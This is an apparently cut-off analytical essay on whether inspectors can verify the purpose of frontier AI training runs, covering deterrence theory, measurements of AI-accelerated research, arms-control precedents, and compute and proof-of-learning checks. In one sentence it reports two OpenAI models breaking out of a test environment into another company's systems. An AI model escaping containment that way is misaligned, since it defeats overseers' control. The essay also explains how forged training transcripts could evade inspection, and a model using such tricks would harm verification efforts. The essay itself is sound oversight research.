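# Whether the Purpose of a Frontier AI Training Run Can Be Verified by Inspection

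## What is a training run, and why would anyone inspect its purpose?

A training run is one continuous use of computing power to set or change the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest runs produce frontier models, the most capable of their day, and only a handful of companies carry them out. Governments and researchers have begun to ask whether an outsider could check what such a run is for. They worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human work, and about the superintelligence that might result. But the same companies also train models simply to sell them. An inspector (called a verifier in the technical literature) would examine the code, data, logs and saved copies of a model and decide whether to believe what the inspected party (the prover) has declared about it.

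### How a frontier model is made

Pre-training comes first. The software splits a very large body of text and other data into small pieces called tokens, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training code then computes the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch of data. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, instead of the loss itself. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities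 for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and says it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

All later training is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A set of such tasks with its grader is called a reinforcement learning environment. Kaplan's examples of what models learn at this stage include solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The balance between pre-training and post-training varies between models. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI having found better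 returns in scaling post-training.

Throughout both stages, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that they can go back if something breaks. One late checkpoint becomes the finished model. Staff usually use it inside the company first (internal deployment), and the public may get it later or never. It is not unusual for a run to end without a product. Anthropic's published charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December. OpenAI had a prototype that it never meant to release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on it because it was one of two OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

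Each stage leaves its own records:

| Stage | What happens | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text and other data | Training code and settings, the data and its mixture, loss logs, checkpoints |
| Post-training | The model practises tasks and learns a manner of behaving | Reinforcement learning environments and graders, transcripts of attempts with their scores, checkpoints |
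| Internal deployment | Staff and their software run the model | Usage logs, the tools and instructions staff gave the model, the jobs it launched |
| Public release | Customers run the model | Usage logs, test results, product documents |

Compute is probably the easiest of these things to estimate from outside, but outsiders still disagree about it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary calculation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest publicly known run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming 300 megawatts of power (enough for some 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) and three months of work at 40% of the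 chips' rated speed.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported the remark as a surprise to the field. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov thought that Mythos and its sibling Fable might well be exceptions, and he used 3×10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Fable. If he is right, the earlier estimate for Mythos was three or four times too high.

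A single run also uses a smaller share of a company's computing than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to chips equal to about 1.7 million H100s, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers covered, had about 0.6 million. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed for Mythos above, OpenAI's whole fleet could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about twenty hours if all of it could be used for one job. But roughly half of the fleet's work in 2025 was inference, which is the running of finished models, and the other half was research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

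### Sabotage, and the need to tell projects apart

A theory of deterrence gives the clearest reason for people outside the company to care about a training run's purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The rival could lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else, so other states have a motive to wreck the project before it finishes. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their ladder of escalation starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run so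 that the finished model performs poorly. It then rises to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, missile strikes on datacenters, and wider hostilities. They present this as the situation that states are already in, and deny that they are recommending attacks.

The targets are "destabilizing AI projects". Hendrycks and colleagues don't say exactly which projects count, but their central case is what they call an intelligence recursion: "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". Their example is an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and they expect that if it arrives, it will come through a recursion.

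The definition above depends heavily on the words "fully autonomous". Nolan reports that by June 2026, Anthropic said Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Under the definition, this is still assisted research as long as people direct it, but the definition doesn't specify how much direction is enough.

States that threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects have to choose which datacenters to target, and inspection could help them decide. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat itself gives a state leverage to demand transparency from its rival, so it need not rely on spies alone to judge whether an attack is justified. They want to spare datacenters that only run consumer services, and they cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed overflights showed that neither side was hiding missile deployments. They also suggest, in what they call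 a speculative proposal, that AI systems could carry out inspections on site. Such a system would read the code and commands and report little more than whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models, whereas human inspectors would almost inevitably learn other secrets.

A datacenter that only serves chatbots to customers is easy to judge because it trains nothing. A company developing its next commercial product is harder to judge because it is creating a new model, and the inspector has to decide whether that model is destabilizing.

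### Can rivals see enough?

Critics challenged this point almost immediately. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that would prefer to prevent advanced AI altogether, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. The deterred state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI thinks a line at fully automated research fails. By the time thousands of AI systems are doing research, there may be very little time left to react, and a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

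Drawing the line earlier, at the training of models that could do such research, is also difficult because frontier capabilities advance broadly. A model that leads the field at programming probably has new ability in AI development too, even if nobody aimed for it. MIRI adds that developers can't predict well how good their next model will be at a given task, and that later training and added software can extend a model's abilities after testers have examined it. The argument for inspection is circular as well, because a state would have to threaten sabotage over a line it can't monitor in order to win the inspections that would let it monitor that line.

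A second critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits. It is mostly about errors in judging a rival's progress. Suppose the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly concludes that China is racing ahead. That mistake could lead to sabotage and retaliation. Or American spies might miss a new model architecture, allowing China to reach superintelligence unopposed. Rivals can watch chips, compute and datacenters, but the article argues that these are poor guides to progress because algorithms, architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost far less than its American counterparts and surprised officials in Washington. Progress might also be too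 fast to track, or spread across too many laboratories. And spies close enough to measure a rival's progress are also close enough to steal its work, which the rival will notice.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that these objections apply to any race to superintelligence. States that can't see clearly what their rivals are doing will be nervous with or without a theory of deterrence, and MAIM at least offers ways to calm them. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to respond. Security at most laboratories is lax enough that a capable state can learn a great deal. Red lines also needn't be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. Red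 lines could become more exact once verification exists.

The reply is right that not knowing what a rival is doing is dangerous with or without MAIM. Its comparison with cyberattacks is weaker, because everybody knows when a power grid goes down, and the only doubt is whether the damage is bad enough to warrant a response. A training run with an undeclared aim need not produce any such event. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by saying that inspection will eventually supply what spying can't. But most of the dispute is about what a rival can see from a distance. An inspector with the code and the checkpoints would know far more than any spy, and would no longer have to guess at algorithms from chip purchases. Opening the records would not settle MIRI's point about programming models, which concerns what the model can do rather than who is allowed to look.

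### The demand to pace AI development

In 2026 employees of the AI companies also took up the question. On July 28 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The commentator Zvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki both signed, and both companies endorsed the text. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They say that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world lacks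 the means to gain more time.

Verification matters because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. According to experts Nolan cites, the laboratories therefore want neutral, government-backed rules under which someone can confirm that a slowdown is happening. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories Zvi quotes, asked for more domestic openness about frontier training and internal deployment, and for international coordination that each side can verify.

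Some ways of slowing AI development don't require a judgement about purpose. The week after the letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* listed several options. The least selective is a temporary pause during which companies may use their compute only to serve customers. Any frontier training would violate that rule, whatever its purpose. Enforcement is harder when a rule permits some development. The group writes that a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, partly because the company knows more and partly because most projects mix the two. Another option would restrict which models may assist with AI research, so auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts. The group thinks this "seems doable with some iteration". The letter's phrase "automated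 AI development" points towards selective rules like these, since it singles out one use of AI.

### A declared coding assistant

A hypothetical company declares a training run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which is very large by 2026 standards. The run will produce a coding assistant that takes a codebase and a request from a customer, then writes, runs and fixes code until the job is done. The pre-training data are general but include a lot of code. Most of the reinforcement learning environments are software tasks, each with a grader that runs tests on the model's code. The company has customers waiting, and everything in its declaration is true.

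The finished model could also run machine-learning experiments. With access to a cluster of chips, it could write a training script, run it, read the loss curve, change a setting and run it again. A thousand copies could do this at once, all night. The company may have planned this use before training, or its engineers may think of it a month after launch. An inspector with the complete records has to decide whether the run was commercial or a step towards automated AI research.

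## Can purpose be verified, or only capability and use?

Whether the coding assistant breaks a rule depends on what the rule forbids. A government could forbid an intention (training a model in order to automate AI research), a capability (training a model that can do it), an activity (letting AI systems carry out the research) or a quantity of compute (any run above a certain size). One run can comply with three of these and break the fourth.

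| The rule forbids | The coding assistant breaks the rule if | The inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| An intention | the company trained it in order to automate AI research | Plans, budgets, messages between managers, testimony from staff |
| A capability | it can do AI research above a set standard | The weights, and a test that measures the ability |
| An activity | copies of it are carrying out AI research | Logs of its use and of the jobs it launches, for as long as the rule applies |
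| A quantity of compute | its training took more than a set number of FLOP | The number of chips, their speed and how long they ran |

Compute is the simplest of the four to check. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its rated speed, so 100,000 of them working at 40% of that speed would need about 87 days to reach the coding assistant's 3×10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector who can count the chips and measure their power use can do this calculation without reading any code. But the inspector can't infer the run's purpose from the result, and prohibited research may not need a run that large.

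To verify a capability, the inspector needs a good test as well as the weights. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A ban on an activity concerns what people do with a model, so even perfect training records can't show compliance. The inspector has to see how the company uses its models and chips, and continue checking after the training run ends.

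Courts routinely establish intention from messages, budgets and sworn testimony, usually after the act. But the code, data, logs and checkpoints of a training run contain little evidence of that kind. Intentions also differ within a company and change over time. The sales staff may want a product while the head of research wants an assistant, and a declaration that was true when the company signed it may be false six months later even if no file has changed.

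Technical proposals for verification mostly leave intention out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the core of the problem as identifying which models, data and code a party used, so that they can be tested. Inspectors would check that the declared models have the required properties and that nobody made large-scale use of AI chips without declaring it. They could check, for example, that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or that it scores below Y on a risk evaluation. The paper adds that determining whether such a rule addresses the original concern takes a separate analysis. A ban on steps towards superintelligence would also have to be translated into technical rules, and if these are poorly chosen, even good inspection will not achieve the ban's aim. Some of the methods the paper discusses, such as staff interviews and whistleblower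 programmes, could reveal a company's intentions, but it proposes them as ways to catch breaches of the technical rules.

### The dual-use argument

A technology is dual-use when the same thing serves both a permitted and a forbidden end. Applied to training runs, the argument that inspection can't establish purpose has five steps:

1. The weights don't reveal what the company wants them for, so the inspector must infer the purpose from records of the run.
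2. A record is evidence of a purpose only if it is likelier to exist when the company has that purpose than when it doesn't.
3. Writing, running and fixing code is most of what customers want from a coding assistant, and it is also a large part of AI research.
4. A company would therefore choose much the same data, training code and practice tasks for either end, and the two runs would leave the same records.
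5. Reading those records therefore leaves the inspector's belief where it was.

Step 2 follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If H is the hypothesis that a run is prohibited and E is the record that the inspector finds, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose an inspector estimates, before seeing any records, that a run has a 10% chance of being prohibited. Out of 1,000 such runs, 100 would be prohibited and 900 commercial. If some feature of the records, perhaps a large share of code in the training data, appears in 90% of prohibited runs and 85% of commercial ones, it would appear in 90 prohibited runs and 765 commercial ones. A run with this feature would have a 90 in 855 chance of being prohibited, or about 10.5%, so the inspector would have learned almost nothing by finding it.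 A feature that appears in 60% of prohibited runs and 5% of commercial ones would appear in 60 prohibited runs and 45 commercial ones, and finding it would raise the chance to 60 in 105, or about 57%.

The percentages are hypothetical, but they show that a record's strength as evidence depends on the ratio between them. The ratio is about 1.06 for the first record and 12 for the second, so the second is much better evidence even though more of the prohibited runs lack it. Verification researchers call a record with a high ratio a signature.

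Weak records add up slowly. Ten independent records like the first would raise the inspector's belief from 10% to about 16%, while two independent records like the second would raise it to 94%. The weak records probably wouldn't be independent, because a code-heavy data mixture, software tasks and graders that run tests all follow from one decision to build a coding model.

Being 57% confident would justify asking for more access, but it would be a bad reason for sabotage, since 45 of the 105 suspicious runs are ordinary commercial ones. The result also depends on the inspector's initial estimate. An inspector who began at 1% would reach only about 11% after finding the stronger record, while one who began at 50% would reach 92%. Two rival governments could therefore agree on every fact in the files and still disagree about whether to act.

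A developer hiding a prohibited purpose will also try to keep the revealing record out of the run. If the record then exists in only 5% of prohibited runs, the same share as in permitted runs, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the record doesn't distinguish between them.

The argument so far uses Bayes' rule to work out what follows if the records are alike, but it doesn't show that they are. Step 4 is a claim about how AI companies work, and there is now some evidence about that.

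### How far laboratories already automate their research

Signs that AI systems helped build a new model are not strong evidence of a training run's purpose, because commercial developers also use AI in their research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI wrote 25% of new code across the company in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026.

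The share is higher in the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI made 91.3% of code changes there as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of requests to merge new code counted as fully autonomous, meaning people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the work repeatedly or rewrote core parts of it.

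The 88% figure shows how often people took part, but not how much they contributed. A change counts as human-steered whether an engineer typed three short corrections or largely rewrote it. The figure still offers one way to quantify the "fully autonomous" research that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter, though it would change if DeepMind set the threshold at two rounds or at ten.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with humans still involved. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)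 explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

Both accounts may be true. The October finding concerns the speed of the whole process, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about what contributes to it. He has also said that AI agents now control part of DeepMind's compute and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the laboratory hasn't disclosed how large that part is and that Kavukcuoglu thinks full recursive self-improvement is still far away. A rule against "recursive self-improvement" might therefore cover DeepMind's ordinary practice or not, depending on whose usage of the term the drafters adopted.

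Faisal also describes a change at DeepMind that supports step 4. The company used to keep separate teams for specialised projects such as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, but now relies on one general-purpose algorithm for both scientific work and products. An inspector at such a laboratory is less likely to find a separate research model to compare with the commercial one.

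The evidence from Anthropic is more detailed, because METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

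METR had to establish that progress had sped up, and then find out why. For the first part, it used Anthropic's AECI, an index of benchmark scores, and estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3, and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. These figures mainly concern tasks with clear answers.

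The cause is less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI would have added about 0.3. EconoTimes notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

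The amount of code that AI writes can be a misleading measure of automation. In a discussion on LessWrong, Thomas Kwa and his readers consider why a large rise in code output need not bring an equal rise in research progress. A team may test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. The parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up also limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s] times faster. If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

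METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much closer to an inspection than foreign espionage could be, but it still left a good deal unresolved. It warns that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers, so readers can see METR's conclusion but can't reproduce most of the reasoning behind it.

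Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" that does not mention purpose. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI's automation of the research must plausibly be the reason. When Anthropic filed to go public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

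The disagreement is over small differences. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall speedup above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

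Measuring an activity is difficult, but more access and better data would narrow METR's range. They would help much less to establish what Anthropic wanted when it began a given training run. METR also drew on surveys, interviews and staffing figures, which an inspector who saw only the files of one run would not have.

For training, step 4 looks mostly right. In early 2024, a record showing that an earlier AI model wrote most of the new model's training code would have been unusual at a commercial developer, and so a good signature. By late 2026, an inspector should expect to find such a record at any leading laboratory, so its ratio must be close to 1. A signature that relies on what commercial developers don't yet do can stop being useful within a year or two.

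People who know the field well also draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Some observers take the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

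Step 4 is much weaker when applied to use. If a company's agents choose experiments, launch them and decide what to try next without waiting for a person, their logs will differ from those of agents that fix customers' code, even if both run on identical weights.

The argument also assumes that each run is either commercial or prohibited. Google's engineers use Gemini models themselves, so the same training run produces a model that serves customers and helps build the next Gemini. When both descriptions are true, the inspector can't use Bayes' rule to choose between them. Someone has to decide in advance which uses are prohibited, and in what amounts.

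### How weapons treaties handle purpose

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because methods for interpreting neural networks haven't matured enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

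Verification worked in the missile case because there was a physical difference to find. There may be no such difference with the coding assistant, since the company can sell a model and also use it for research. Better interpretability could show what the model has learned, but the company's plans for it are not in the weights. The treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are a closer match, because they deal with materials with both peaceful and military uses.

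The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 makes purpose part of the definition of a chemical weapon. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", such as industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The exemption lasts only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". For example, thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks and also a precursor of mustard gas, and an ink manufacturer may hold only the kinds and amounts of such chemicals that it could use to make ink.

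This condition gives inspectors something to measure. At plants that handle chemicals such as thiodiglycol, they compare production and consumption with what the state has declared, look for signs that anyone has diverted material, and check that the most dangerous agents are absent. Those agents, such as sarin, have hardly any civilian use, and a country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes.

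The test of types carries over to AI reasonably well. An inspector can ask whether the data and practice tasks in a run make sense for the declared product, and demand an explanation for any that no customer would pay for. The test of quantities doesn't carry over as well. An ink factory can use only so much thiodiglycol, but customers will generally pay for a more capable model, so a commercial developer has a reason to use as much compute as it can afford. There is also no obvious counterpart to sarin, since plenty of ordinary businesses would buy even a model that is good at machine-learning research.

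**Biological weapons.** Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 likewise bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But the treaty created no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

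The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it by building an enormous biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. AI companies will probably raise the second objection too.

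In both biology and AI, small stocks matter. A laboratory can grow a large culture from a tiny sample, and a company can copy a model's weights much faster than that. But a large training run is easier to find than a hidden fermenter because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. The Soviet case is a warning against relying on a purpose clause alone, although it is weaker evidence about what inspectors could achieve, since the treaty did not provide for any.

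Nuclear inspectors largely do not have to establish a state's motive. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1972 model safeguards agreement sets the goal of timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons "or for purposes unknown". For plutonium, the agency counts 8 kilograms as a significant quantity. Inspectors take a facility's opening stock, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out and compare the result with what is there. If too much is missing, the state has to explain the shortfall, even if nobody has proved that it was building a bomb.

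Inspectors sometimes have to consider purpose anyway. In its December 2015 report on Iran's past nuclear work, the IAEA considered a type of detonator suited to a nuclear device and acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of such detonators was growing. Wider ordinary use makes them weaker evidence of a forbidden aim, and the same is true of AI-written training code.

The accounting method is probably the most useful of these precedents for AI. On the figures above, the coding assistant needs about 208 million chip-hours. If the datacenter's chips ran 5% longer than the declared jobs required, the company would have to account for about 10 million chip-hours, or roughly 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, however it had used them. The second check that Baker and colleagues propose, for undeclared uses of large-scale compute, works the same way.

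The comparison fails in two ways. First, most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, so commercial demand stops well short of the dangerous product. AI has no such gap, because the most capable models are also the ones companies most want to sell. Second, a country that takes plutonium from a store leaves less behind, but a company that copies its coding assistant to a research cluster still has the original. An inspector would have to find the copy in the records of the cluster that runs it.

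## Can an inspector know that the records are genuine and complete?

So far the coding assistant's developer has been honest and has given the inspector its real files. An inspector from a rival government can't count on that. A developer could hand over convincing records of a run that never took place. It could also hand over the true records of a commercial run while carrying out another run in a different building, and checking those records would not reveal the second run. To know that the records are genuine, inspectors have to tie them to what the chips actually computed. They also have to show that no chips were doing other work, or they can't know that the records are complete.

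### Tying the files to the chips

Much of the work on this problem goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a scheme that relies on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight in a model file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file today and prove later which file it had.

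The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of the copy.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
3. For every hash, the developer supplies a training transcript. This contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints saved along the way.
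4. On a small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, they test whether the transcript would really have produced the weights behind the hash.
5. The inspectors compare the transcript with the rule, which might limit total compute, the share of reinforcement learning or the model's score on a benchmark.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security, so inspectors have to handle the chips in person. Most ways of defeating it leave physical damage, and inspectors need to find only one damaged or incriminating chip.

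Inspectors also don't need to see many chips. Suppose a rule requires developers to declare any run above 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, and a company with 1.7 million H100s (Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025) secretly trains a model with twice that much compute. If each chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average, then by Shavit's formula, inspecting about 70 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. This probability applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot from before the threshold isn't evidence of a violation.

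Smaller runs take more work to catch. Shavit estimates that catching every run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The same chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot easily detect neural network training. Shavit therefore accepts that some chips would be exempt at first. The scheme could then show only that no prohibited training took place on the chips the owner had opened to monitoring.

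### Re-running a sample

The test in step 4 builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues (2021) devised for disputes over who owns a model. The checker picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W₁ and W₂, then trains from W₁ on the declared data for the declared number of steps to get new weights, W₂′. The segment passes if the distance between W₂ and W₂′ is below a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because chips introduce tiny numerical differences, so the new weights drift from the original even when the records are accurate.

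Checking every segment would cost as much as the original training, so the checker takes a random sample. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the checker re-runs k of them, the chance of including at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of segments are false, re-running 300 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. The number of re-runs needed for a given share of false segments does not depend on the length of the training run. But if only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 re-runs have about a 3% chance of finding one. Random re-running can therefore catch a developer who has replaced a large part of the record, but it will probably miss one short false episode.

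The formula also assumes that a false segment always fails. If a forgery passes half the time, the 95% falls to about 78%. Researchers soon produced false transcripts that passed the original test. An inspector also faces a better-equipped opponent than the thief in an ownership dispute, who doesn't know how the model was trained and wants to spend less than the training cost. A government hiding a prohibited run knows exactly how it trained the model and might be willing to pay for the run twice. Shavit left the design of a provably secure test as an open problem.

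In the meantime, the developer could hand over hashes of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger has to guess which tests to prepare for.

Advance commitment works badly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data as it goes. This gap was fairly minor in 2023, but for the coding assistant it covers most of what happens after pre-training. An inspector would have to check that the model produced the recorded attempts, and then re-run the updates based on them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for checking the attempts, which compares each recorded token with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced under the same conditions, including the same random seed, and allows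 for harmless numerical noise. For the updates, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes that the trainer keep a log of how its chips rounded numbers, which an auditor with different hardware can use to reproduce the training.

Re-running also takes a lot of computing. If the coding assistant's developer saved 10,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running 300 of the segments between them would repeat 3% of the run, or 9×10²⁴ FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s working at 40% of rated speed would need about 260 days. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would cut this to 26 days, but each checkpoint can take terabytes of storage.

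### Testing whether the model saw the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper test as part of what they called proof-of-training-data. It uses the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. For a declared piece of data d and a checkpoint W, the checker calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on similar data the model has not seen − loss on d.

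If the model has just trained on d, its loss on d is unusually low, so M is high. The effect fades as training continues. Suppose the transcript places a batch of code between checkpoints 11 and 12. M should then be near zero at checkpoint 11, jump at checkpoint 12 and shrink again later. If it never jumps, the model probably didn't train on that batch at that point.

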